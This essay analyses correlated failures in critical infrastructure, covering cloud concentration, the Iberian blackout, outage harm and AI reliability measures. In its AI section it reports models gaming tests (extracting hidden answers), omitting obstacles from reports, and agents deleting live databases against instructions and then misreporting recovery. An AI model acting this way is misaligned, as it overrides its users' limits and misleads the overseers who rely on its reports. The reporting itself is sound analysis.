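Models that make different mistakes can still fail together if they run on the same cloud or read the same corrupted data. *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), describes an AI supply chain that includes training data, model files, software libraries, hardware, cloud hosting and update channels. An attacker who compromises any of these could harm many otherwise unconnected organisations.

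One paper describes a power grid operator whose AI assistant consults manuals and vendor notices. An attacker alters one of these sources, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching operation, and a tired engineer accepts it. Other tools then use the same false information. The scenario is hypothetical, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely it is, but the example shows how tampering with one shared source could make several safeguards fail at once, including the person who is supposed to catch the error.

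Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sold about three fifths of the world's cloud infrastructure services in 2025. Financial regulators have done the most to respond to this concentration. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must keep registers of their technology contracts, assess whether they depend too heavily on one supplier, and plan how to leave suppliers that support critical functions. In November 2025, European supervisors used these registers to designate 19 suppliers as critical. The list includes the three large cloud companies but not OpenAI or Anthropic, although banks can also use AI models through the listed cloud companies. Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave financial regulators similar powers over critical suppliers, and the regulators' detailed rules took effect in January 2025.

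The registers are partial evidence against Geer's claim that nobody can estimate shared dependence, at least for one sector and for suppliers that appear in a contract. They might not reveal a component several suppliers down the chain, such as the compiler in Geer's example.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. Neither EU law limits how many organisations may rely on one supplier or model.

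### Better systems that fail together more often

In the three-system example, the chance that all three fail is very nearly β × p, where β is the share of failures with a common cause and p is the chance that one system fails. Making each system more reliable lowers this product only if p falls by a larger factor than β rises. The table continues the example with invented values.

| | Chance that one system fails | Share with a common cause | Chance that all three fail |
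|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 5% | 5 in 10,000 |
| All failures ten times rarer | 0.1% | 5% | 0.5 in 10,000 |
| Only separate failures ten times rarer | 0.145% | 34% | 5 in 10,000 |
| Separate failures ten times rarer, shared ones twice as common | 0.195% | 51% | 10 in 10,000 |

In the last row, each system is five times as reliable as at the start, but the chance of losing all three has doubled. A survey of operators about their own outages would show only the improvement.

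There are reasons to expect β to rise. Engineers learn most from the failures they see often, which mostly affect one system at a time. If Knight and Leveson were right that testing removes unusual mistakes first, the faults that remain in well-tested software will tend to be those that many programs share. The most accurate language models make the most similar errors. And when one supplier becomes clearly better than the rest, customers have good reason to switch to it.

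But engineers can also address shared causes directly. Releasing updates in stages limits how many machines a mistake can reach. AWS switched off its faulty directory automation worldwide pending a fix, and is adding a limit on how much capacity a health check can remove at once. These measures work best on faults that appear quickly. A staged release would probably have exposed the fault in CrowdStrike's file within minutes, but not the one in Microsoft's fix, which caused no trouble for more than three months.

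A shared cause can therefore make the loss of every backup hundreds of times more likely than if the backups failed independently, even when it accounts for only one failure in twenty. It is unknown whether that chance is now rising or falling, because it depends on β, the share of failures that have a shared cause, and nobody publishes β for cloud services or AI models. Nuclear regulators can estimate β for pumps and generators because they have decades of records of failures and near misses, collected under common definitions. To make similar estimates possible, cloud and AI companies would have to report their failures in the same way, including shared faults they caught before anything stopped working.

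## What turns a disruption into a catastrophe

A shared fault can take down thousands of systems at once, but no such fault has yet come close to causing a catastrophe. The harm depends on how many services fail, how widely they fail, how long they stay down, and what substitutes remain. These four factors largely determine q, the chance that a serious failure becomes a catastrophe.

| | Services lost | Extent | Duration | Substitutes |
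|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPS hospital, August 2026 | Most computer systems | One hospital | At least 11 days | Other hospitals |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Whatever ran on the crashed machines | Worldwide | Hours to ten days | Unaffected computers, paper |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Mainly email | Several countries | One day | Phones, Teams chat |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Almost everything electrical | Two countries | 12 to 16 hours | Batteries, generators, cash |

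Each of these failures was mild in at least one respect. As a rough approximation, harm is proportional to

services lost × people affected × hours × u

where u is the share of the lost work that no substitute covers. If paper, phones and neighbouring hospitals cover 95 percent of the work, u is 0.05. If they cover only 80 percent, u is 0.2, and the same outage does four times as much harm.

The factors also affect one another. When more services fail, fewer remain to replace them, and most substitutes wear out over time.

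### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, a fault in the power grid, not in computers, cut electricity to mainland Spain and Portugal. It stopped computers along with nearly everything else. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) lists trains, traffic lights, cash machines, phone connections and internet access among the services that failed.

In the final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, a 49-member expert panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations in the grid, gaps in voltage control and sudden disconnections of generators in Spain. Generators disconnect to avoid damage when the voltage gets too high. If they were helping to hold the voltage down, losing them raises it further, and more generators disconnect. Euronews (2026) reports that the panel considered the failure to control high voltage a key factor, but not the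 only one.

The cascade in the Iberian blackout took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. Automatic systems cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* explains that this defence works when power is short but could not stop a collapse caused by excess voltage.

Portugal had its whole transmission system back by 00:22 the next morning and Spain by 04:00, according to Power Peak Digest.

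The death toll of the 2025 Iberian blackout is uncertain. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* mentions eight reported deaths in Spain and Portugal. Reports can miss indirect deaths, such as those caused by a late ambulance, so researchers also compare total deaths with the number expected. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (2025) estimates 147 extra deaths in Spain over three days, with a 95 percent range from 35 fewer than expected to 330 more. The blackout may have killed a few hundred people, or too few to show up in the statistics.

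Estimates of the blackout's cost to Spain differ by a factor of four. The business lobby CEOE put it at 1.6 billion euros, or 0.1 percent of GDP, according to Insurance Journal's *Companies Count the Costs After Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025). The government's preliminary upper limit was 800 million euros, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025). CaixaBank used card payments and cash withdrawals to estimate a cost of nearly 400 million euros, according to The Brussels Times' *Blackout cost Spain €400 million* (2025). Payment data measure missed purchases better than they measure damage to industrial ovens or spoiled meat, so the bank's figure is probably too low.

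Spain's death rate would not have stayed the same through five years without power. At a constant 330 deaths every 16 hours, the highest rate in that range, a million deaths would have taken more than five years.

### How harm grows with time

At first, much of the harm from an outage is delay. Spanish households spent 34 percent less than usual on the day of the blackout, according to CaixaBank Research. Carta and Moreno Azofra (2025) found in *28A* that card spending was 14 percent above normal the next day and 37 percent above average the day after that. CaixaBank found that later spending made up for only part of the loss.

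Losing email does harm slowly. During Microsoft's day-long outage, many people could phone or wait. After a week, companies would start to miss orders and legal deadlines, but they would also have set up other ways to communicate.

Payments depend more on stocks of cash. If only cards fail, people can use the notes in their wallets for a day or two and then go to a cash machine. In the Spanish blackout, the machines had no power either, and cash withdrawals fell by 25 percent in the affected areas just when people needed cash most. *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025) attributes the fall in retail payments mainly to businesses that could not complete sales without backup systems. If payments stopped for weeks, employers could not pay wages and suppliers might stop delivering food to shops.

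The harm from a power cut jumps as each reserve runs out. Batteries at phone masts typically last a few hours. Hospitals usually store enough generator fuel for a few days, and after that they need deliveries from depots whose pumps may have no power.

Losing the water supply is the most dangerous disruption. Gravity keeps water flowing from towers and hillside reservoirs after the pumps stop, often for about a day. Then taps and hydrants run dry and toilets stop flushing. People can survive only about three days without drinking water, so tankers and bottled water have to arrive quickly.

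To illustrate these jumps with invented numbers, suppose a power cut does 1 unit of harm per hour while batteries last, 5 units per hour once they run out at 8 hours, and 50 units per hour once generators run out of fuel at 72 hours.

| Length of outage | Total harm |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 8 |
| 1 day | 88 |
| 3 days | 328 |
| 1 week | 5,128 |
| 30 days | 32,728 |

A week-long outage lasts a little over twice as long as a three-day one but does nearly 16 times as much harm. Outages shorter than three days provide no data on the most harmful stage. Almost all the computing failures described so far ended before that stage or left people with electricity, water and food.

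### Months or years without power

Researchers have to use models to study longer losses. In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) modelled how the US food supply depends on the power grid, fuel, the internet, transport and workers. They checked the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts, then simulated two attacks on the US grid.

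In the first simulation, a cyberattack severely damages the grid and recovery takes weeks or months. People eat much less, but there is probably still enough food for everyone if it is shared fairly. In the second, a nuclear weapon explodes high above the country and its electromagnetic pulse destroys electrical equipment. Recovery takes a year, which could lead to famine. Fair sharing matters because people can starve in a country with enough food if they can't reach it or pay for it. Venezuela is only one test, and its blackouts were far shorter than a year.

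Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, asked what would happen to harvests if the whole world lost electricity and industry. They studied corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which supply 57 percent of the calories people eat. They divided the world's farmland into small cells and fitted a statistical model to predict each cell's yield from its fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. They then lowered the farming inputs to the levels that would remain after such a disaster.

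In the first year, farmers have about a tenth of their usual fertilizer and pesticides and no electric irrigation pumps, but existing diesel stocks keep their machines running. From the second year, they have no fuel, manufactured fertilizer or pesticides, and rely on animals and manure instead.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, from second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
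| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Industrialized regions lose the most, up to 75 percent in places such as Central Europe. Africa loses less, about 26 percent on average, because many of its farmers already use few of these inputs.

World food reserves last four to seven months. If food supply fell by 30 percent in the first year and 45 percent in the second, the shortages would equal 3.6 and 5.4 months of normal consumption. Reserves would cover the first year's shortage and run out during the second year. People could survive longer by eating corn and soybeans that now feed livestock. But reserves help only if someone can move them, and Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport still works.

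The model compares places that use modern inputs today with places that don't, so it treats a farm that loses its tractor as if it had never had one. But the farmer may not know how to work with animals, and the farm's seeds may be bred for heavy fertilizer use. The model omits both problems, so the real losses would probably be larger. It also predicts higher rice yields without pesticides, a sign that some of its correlations aren't causal.

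The study names four possible triggers: electromagnetic pulses, solar storms, coordinated cyberattacks, and a pandemic so deadly that people stop going to work. Only the cyberattacks operate through computers, but all four do more harm to a society that relies more on electricity and computing.

These scenarios differ from the outages on record mainly in how long they last. Large power transformers take 12 to 24 months to make, while staff can usually reinstall software in days. A computing failure is therefore much more likely to last for months if it destroys physical equipment or people can't restart what has stopped.

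### The fragile world hypothesis

A society might gradually lose its ability to recover and not notice the loss. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* proposes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

He uses farming as an example. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbours if it lost one of them. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, computer chips and remote servers, and its neighbours need the same ones. If a system needs all of its N parts, and part i fails with probability F_i, then

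P(system fails) = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

If each part has a 1 percent chance of failing, a system of three parts fails about 3 percent of the time and a system of 100 parts fails about 63 percent of the time.

The formula assumes that failures are independent and that no part has a backup. Manheim acknowledges that computer networks are a counterexample, because engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail. But he argues that engineers save money by providing only enough backups for the faults they expect, so unexpected faults can still bring the networks down.

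He adds three conditions for fragility to lead to collapse. People must be unable to replace the complex system with a simpler one. Failures must be rare enough that, before one happens, technology grows far beyond what people can maintain or replace. And failures must either spread from system to system or have a common source.

The condition that failures are rare adds to Geer's argument. Suppose an old method stays usable for ten years after a new one replaces it, until people have scrapped the equipment and the workers who knew it have left. If the new system fails at random about once every three years, the chance that it runs for ten years without failing is 4 percent. If it fails about once every 30 years, the chance is 72 percent. A more reliable system is therefore more likely to have its first failure after the old method is gone. Manheim suggests that by then technology may be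 four or five steps past the last safe version.

He says the hypothesis holds only if at least one critical system, such as farming or transport, keeps becoming more efficient and less resilient, society does not become so rich that it can easily afford backups everywhere, and weaknesses remain hard to find. He expects companies to spend too little on resilience because a company can't lose more than it is worth, while its failure may also harm everyone who depends on it.

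The companies' incentives are a good reason to expect some underinvestment, but they don't show that collapse is inevitable. Any constant yearly risk, however small, makes collapse almost certain over unlimited time, even if fragility doesn't grow. If the risk instead started at 0.1 percent a year and halved every ten years, the chance of collapse over all future time would be only about 1.5 percent. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether overall fragility is rising, which Manheim supports with examples and incentives but doesn't measure.

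### The restart problem

Repair can be slow even when nothing is broken, because the systems that people need for repairs may depend on the systems that failed. Most large power stations, for example, need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Restarting a grid without outside power is called a black start, and it goes roughly like this:

1. A station that can start by itself, often a hydroelectric plant with batteries or a small diesel generator, begins to produce power.
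2. Operators send that power along a line to a larger station, which uses it to start.
3. They reconnect customers in small groups, keeping supply and demand in balance. If the balance slips too far, equipment disconnects and they have to start again.
4. They join these separate islands of power once their voltages and frequencies match.

Power Peak Digest reports that some of the Iberian operators' early black-start attempts failed and that certain lines disconnected repeatedly. But Spain could also draw power from France and Morocco, whose grids were still running. If those grids had failed too, Spain would have had to rely on black starts alone.

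Grid operators also need to talk to power stations and repair crews. Suppose a restart takes 10 hours with working communications and 40 without, and that backup batteries keep communications running for 8 hours. Operators finish 80 percent of the work in that time and need another 8 hours for the rest, or 16 in total. If the batteries last only 4 hours, the restart takes 28. (Grid companies often have their own communication networks for this reason, but those need backup power too.)

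Computing has similar loops. In October 2021, a mistake during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet. Engineers could not repair the network remotely because their tools ran on it, and security measures slowed them down when they went to the data centres. The outage lasted about six hours. Restarting can also overload a system, as it did at AWS in 2025.

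Nobody knows how long it would take to restart the whole internet. *On Digital Ubiquity*, a 2025 column in Communications of the ACM, says it "really isn't entirely clear" whether anyone could do it after a total shutdown, such as an extreme solar storm might cause. Engineers would need to know what information has to go where, and how to get it there without a network. The manuals, software and contact lists they need might be stored online.

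Engineers routinely restart individual networks, and Iraq's internet comes back after each exam shutdown, but the rest of the world's internet is running during these restarts. Nobody can switch off the whole internet to practise restarting it, the way a power company can rehearse a black start on part of its grid. Engineers could probably get local networks running and then connect them, much as grid operators join islands of power. Nobody knows whether that would take days or months, and the number of deaths could depend on how long it took.

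### From failure to catastrophe

To show that a failure could become a catastrophe, someone has to explain how it starts, why it spreads, why nobody stops it, and why people can't recover in time. Sienicki and Sienicki want separate evidence for each step. They cite network models in which failures cascade between interdependent systems, but point out that applying these models to real infrastructure requires evidence about its connections and safeguards.

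The Iberian blackout went through the first three steps in about 90 seconds. Faults on the grid started it, rising voltage spread it, and the automatic defences failed to stop it, but recovery then worked. A blackout like this would become a catastrophe only if something prevented or greatly delayed recovery, such as destroyed transformers or a failed restart.

Recovery can also become harder as a crisis continues. A communications failure slows the emergency response, and slower repairs prolong the failure. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a society may still have the equipment and experts it needs but lose the ability to get them to the right place. They also note that a good response can break such feedback loops.

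An important objection to catastrophe scenarios is that people live in many different places and adapt. Some research supports this. *Non-food needs if industry is disabled* finds that nearly everyone could have water, heating and transport in the short and medium term without industry, partly by fitting ships with sails and moving people closer to food. In the farming study, the first year's diesel would give people time to build carts and learn older methods. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) argues that in the reverse disaster, where farming stops but industry survives, large US food reserves would give people time to produce alternative foods.

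But these studies consider only one kind of loss or assume favourable conditions. Factories can't make alternative foods without power, and wind-powered ships help only if people convert them before the food runs out. Jehn (2024) describes the global food trade as resilient to minor disruptions but vulnerable to major ones, so food might run out quickly in countries that depend on imports.

The objection applies mainly to recovery. It doesn't show that a failure won't start or spread, and it applies to intervention only if people can act before the damage is done. It is strongest against claims of extinction, since some groups would probably survive even a very long loss of power. It is much weaker against claims of catastrophe as defined here, because a million deaths is only about one person in 8,000. If 99.9 percent of the world's population adapted, about eight million people would still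 die.

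## How AI changes the rate and kind of failure

AI can make failures more or less frequent, but it can also produce failures that existing defences don't catch. People can't start recovering from a failure until somebody notices it. When a hospital's record system crashes, nurses notice within minutes and switch to paper forms. If a language model leaves a drug allergy out of a patient summary, the summary still looks normal, and staff may not notice the omission until the patient reacts.

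### Four differences from ordinary software

Programmers can write down what an ordinary program should do and check the code against that description. When the program fails, engineers can usually find the fault, as CrowdStrike did after its 2024 crash. Developers train a language model on examples instead of writing the rules it follows, and then test a sample of its behaviour. Thapa and colleagues point out that the people who secured power, water and hospital systems assumed that software would stay within known bounds and that humans would have time to make decisions, but AI fits neither assumption well.

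A model may also answer the same question differently on different attempts. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, on questions about real spreadsheets and reports. The model answered 62.5 percent of them correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The rest include questions it always got wrong and questions it sometimes got right, and only repeated testing can tell these apart. Passing a test once is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for a model than for an ordinary program.

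Ordinary software often fails by stopping, as Microsoft's email gateway did in November 2026. It can also act wrongly. The 737 MAX's software pushed the nose down, and an Amazon program deleted addresses that were still in use. AI agents, language models that can run programs and take other actions, seem more likely to keep going and do the wrong thing. When the nonprofit METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test instead of solving the problem. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. An ordinary program that can't do a task usually returns an error, but here the result looked like success.

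AI can also cause trouble by stopping. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless cars halted at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff for confirmation. So many cars sent requests at once that the responses were delayed. Stopping is usually the safe choice for a single car that can't interpret a situation, but it is less safe when many cars do it during an emergency.

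Errors in AI output are often hard to see. OpenAI's researchers find that work their agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). OpenAI also found that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

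Automatic tests don't catch every problem in AI-written code. METR (2025) gave an early-2025 model real programming jobs from open-source projects, and its code passed the projects' tests 38 percent of the time. Reviewers read a sample of the changes and found none that a project could have accepted without further work. Newer models are much better at programming, but a test still checks only what its author thought to include.

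Errors in ordinary software can also go unnoticed for years. Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers for theft and false accounting based on figures from its Horizon accounting system, which had faults that made money appear to be missing. The difference between AI and ordinary software is therefore one of degree. Many errors in ordinary software cause a crash or an impossible number, while a language model's errors usually appear in the same fluent prose as its correct answers.

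AI and conventional software can both spread an error quickly, because a company can send one update to all its users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time, and the new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. The update reached users over about two days, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes because crashing computers left little doubt that something was wrong. The AI fault spread more slowly but lasted much longer, since people had to recognize that a change of tone was a fault.

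### Doing a task and doing it reliably

METR's best-known measurements show how much difficulty a model can handle, and how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get harder. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
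2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes people.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the agent's 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is defined the same way.

A horizon of two hours measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

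In spring 2026, METR put the 50 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute put the model's 80 percent horizon at about 3 hours, while Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads it as 4 hours. The gap was proportionally wider for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes on METR's older set of tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

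Even an 80 percent success rate is far below what most essential services need. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50 percent bar doesn't measure reliability and that no data exist for 95 or 99 percent. METR explains that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Without such data, the only option is to extend METR's curve, which has roughly the form

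p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours, b is about 0.84.

| Success rate required | Longest task the curve allows |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours |
| 95% | 29 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |
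| 99.9% | 16 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolations and could be far off. If some of METR's short tasks are faulty, for example, the model may be more reliable on easy work than the curve suggests. But the table shows that the longest task the model can complete shrinks steeply as the required reliability rises, by a factor of about 230 between 50 and 99 percent.

Critical services need even higher reliability. Telephone companies have traditionally aimed for 99.999 percent availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Availability is a share of time, while METR's figures are shares of tasks, so the two are only loosely comparable. A bank that processes a million payments a day would get ten wrong each day at 99.999 percent accuracy and 10,000 wrong at 99 percent. The airliner target of one dangerous failure per billion flight hours is stricter still.

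People don't meet these standards individually either. A handbook that nuclear engineers have used since the 1980s puts the chance of many routine slips, such as skipping a written step, at a few in a thousand. Services reach high reliability by surrounding fallible people with checks, and they could do the same with AI. How well this works depends partly on whether the errors are random. METR reports that GPT-5, whose 50 percent horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded at a third of tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning it would have caught only some of its failures.

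### The newest measurements

METR published harder tests in November 2026. They include much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on how well public models can help with AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

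METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace. If they do, the 99.9 percent horizon would grow from 16 seconds to an hour in about eight doublings, or less than two and a half years. The argument that AI is too unreliable for critical work could therefore quickly become outdated.

There is reason to doubt such a fast change because measurements of the longest tasks are very uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). Only five of the 228 tasks then in use were 16 hours or longer. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and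 relied on estimates for the rest.

The test tasks are also easier than real work in some respects, because they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself admits very few of its tasks penalize mistakes. A programmer in a test can try another command when one fails, but in a power station's control room or a live database, the first wrong command may already have done the damage.

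Results from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Naam calculates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, about 16 minutes at OpenAI.

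Some of OpenAI's improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, as the company acknowledges in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers also have good reason to give their agents the hardest problems they might solve, which keeps the success rate low, whereas a utility would presumably choose tasks it knew the agent could do. Even so, the same progress looks much smaller when measured by the failure rate, which is the rate used in the formula for expected harm. Success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, while failures fell by only 30 percent, from 77 to 54 percent of tasks.

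### Failures in which AI took part

DORA, a research group at Google, surveys software teams every year about how often they release changes and how often those changes cause problems. In its 2024 survey, a 25 percent increase in AI use was associated with an estimated 7.2 percent drop in the stability of releases. DORA suggested that AI makes it easy to write more code at once, and that larger changes are riskier. In 2025, teams that used more AI released software faster, but their releases were still less stable. These are correlations in what people say about their own teams, and teams under pressure to release quickly might both use more AI and break more things.

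In 2025, Veracode, which sells tools for finding security flaws, had more than 100 AI models write code for 80 tasks and found a known type of security flaw in 45 percent of the results. It chose tasks in which a programmer could easily introduce such a flaw. It didn't give the same tasks to people, so the figure doesn't show that AI writes less secure code than people do.

Companies have confirmed that AI tools were involved in at least a few data losses and interruptions. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to make no more changes without permission. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would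 keep test databases separate from live ones.

The role of AI in a later case at Amazon is disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to a system two months earlier, and that the agent had decided to delete the system's environment and rebuild it. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that only one service, which customers use to track their spending, had failed in one of its regions in mainland China. It blamed an engineer whose access rights were too broad and said that any tool could have caused the same problem.

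Amazon is right that narrower access would have prevented the interruption. But the agent's decision may also have been a cause, because an engineer with the same access might not have deleted anything. Both explanations also fit the Replit case, where the agent made a bad decision and no safeguard kept it from the live data. As agents do more of the work, access rights that seemed harmless when only careful people held them become more dangerous.

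AI services also have ordinary outages, which matter more as people rely more on the services. In June 2025, a routine operating system update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network, and ChatGPT was partly or wholly unavailable for much of a day, although the model itself hadn't failed.

These cases can't show how much AI contributes to outages overall, because companies seldom say whether a person or a model wrote the faulty code, and sometimes they may not know. A handful of confirmed cases could mean that AI causes few outages or that few companies report its role.

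### AI that finds faults and repairs them

AI's ability to find flaws is better documented than its effect on outages. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a two-year competition in which AI systems searched large programs for flaws without human help. The organizers had planted flaws in widely used software. The finalists' systems found 54 of them and patched 43, submitting a patch in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average, far less than a security specialist would charge for days of searching.

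Similar tools have since found many flaws in software that people use every day. Google said in October 2025 that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, with people reviewing each one. In two weeks early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser, 14 of which its maker, Mozilla, rated highly severe. Firefox already had expert reviewers and years of automatic testing, so this result suggests that AI can find faults that earlier checks missed.

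In 2025, maintainers of the data-transfer program curl fixed about 50 bugs that a researcher had found with AI tools. They also received so many worthless AI-written reports that they stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January 2026. The researcher's reports seem to have been more useful because a skilled person checked the AI's results before sending them.

OpenAI's agents are also good at monitoring. They succeeded on their own in 79 percent of tasks that involved overseeing the training of new models, compared with 35 percent for launching the training and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. Agents have also taken over some troubleshooting from OpenAI's support teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. But in the first half of 2026, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still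 needed at least one human intervention.

Monitoring a system is a good use for imperfect AI, because an AI that misses one problem in five can still catch four that nobody would have seen. This works only if the company keeps its other alarms, because without them the problems that the AI misses go unnoticed.

After a flaw is found, it remains dangerous until somebody writes a fix, tests it and installs it on every affected machine. A small water company may take months to install it. In the meantime, attackers can learn about the flaw by studying the published fix, or find it themselves with a similar AI model, and exploit it.

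### What would decide the net effect

Many outages begin with a change to software, so a version of the expected-harm formula for changes can show how the two effects combine:

yearly harm from changes = d × f × C

d is the number of changes a year, f is the share of changes that cause a failure, and C is the average harm per failure, which depends largely on how quickly people fix the failure. AI probably raises d and lowers C, and it could raise or lower f.

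Suppose that AI lets a company release 60 percent more changes and speeds up repairs enough that each failure does 40 percent less harm. If 5 percent of changes still cause a failure, yearly harm falls by 4 percent (1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96). Harm instead rises by 15 percent if AI-written code raises the failure rate to 6 percent, and falls by 23 percent if AI review lowers it to 4 percent. One extra failure per hundred changes is therefore enough to make harm rise instead of fall, and surveys like DORA's are too imprecise to detect a difference that small.

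Software companies could settle much of the question of how AI affects failures, since they record their own changes and failures. They would have to publish how many changes AI wrote, how often those changes caused failures compared with similar changes by people, and how long repairs took with and without AI. A fair comparison would have to account for difficulty, because engineers may give AI the easy jobs.

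AI could prevent most small failures and still make a very large one more likely, if agents have wide access to systems that many others depend on, or if people replace independent checks with a second model that makes the same mistakes as the first. Thapa and colleagues recommend bounded deployment, which limits an agent's permissions and connections, requires human approval for dangerous steps, and keeps a way to undo what the agent does. For rare failures, these limits matter more than the agent's average accuracy. An agent that is right 99.9 percent of the time but can delete a national payment system may be more dangerous than one that is right 90 percent of the time and can only suggest changes.

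Such limits slow the agent down and cost money, so companies may loosen them after a year without an accident, much as they give up paper fallbacks.

### Counting AI incidents

Volunteers and researchers maintain the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm or near-harm involving AI, mostly from the news. Stanford's yearly AI Index counts 149 incidents in the database for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025.

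This doesn't show that AI systems fail more often, because people also used them far more. The table divides each count by the approximate number of weekly ChatGPT users near the end of that year.

| | Incidents | Weekly ChatGPT users | Incidents per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 149 | 100 million | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 233 | 300 million | 0.8 |
| 2025 | 362 | 800 million | 0.45 |

By this measure, incidents became about 70 percent rarer relative to use. The measure is a poor one, included only to show how much the choice of measure matters. Many incidents have nothing to do with ChatGPT, and one person may ask it a single question a week while another runs agents all day. Dividing incidents by tasks completed, hours of use or decisions made without human review would give different trends, but nobody publishes those figures for AI as a whole.

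The counts have other problems. Many entries describe fraud with faked voices or videos, in which the AI did what its user wanted. Journalists take more interest in AI than they did in 2023, and the database contains few errors of the kind that nobody notices.

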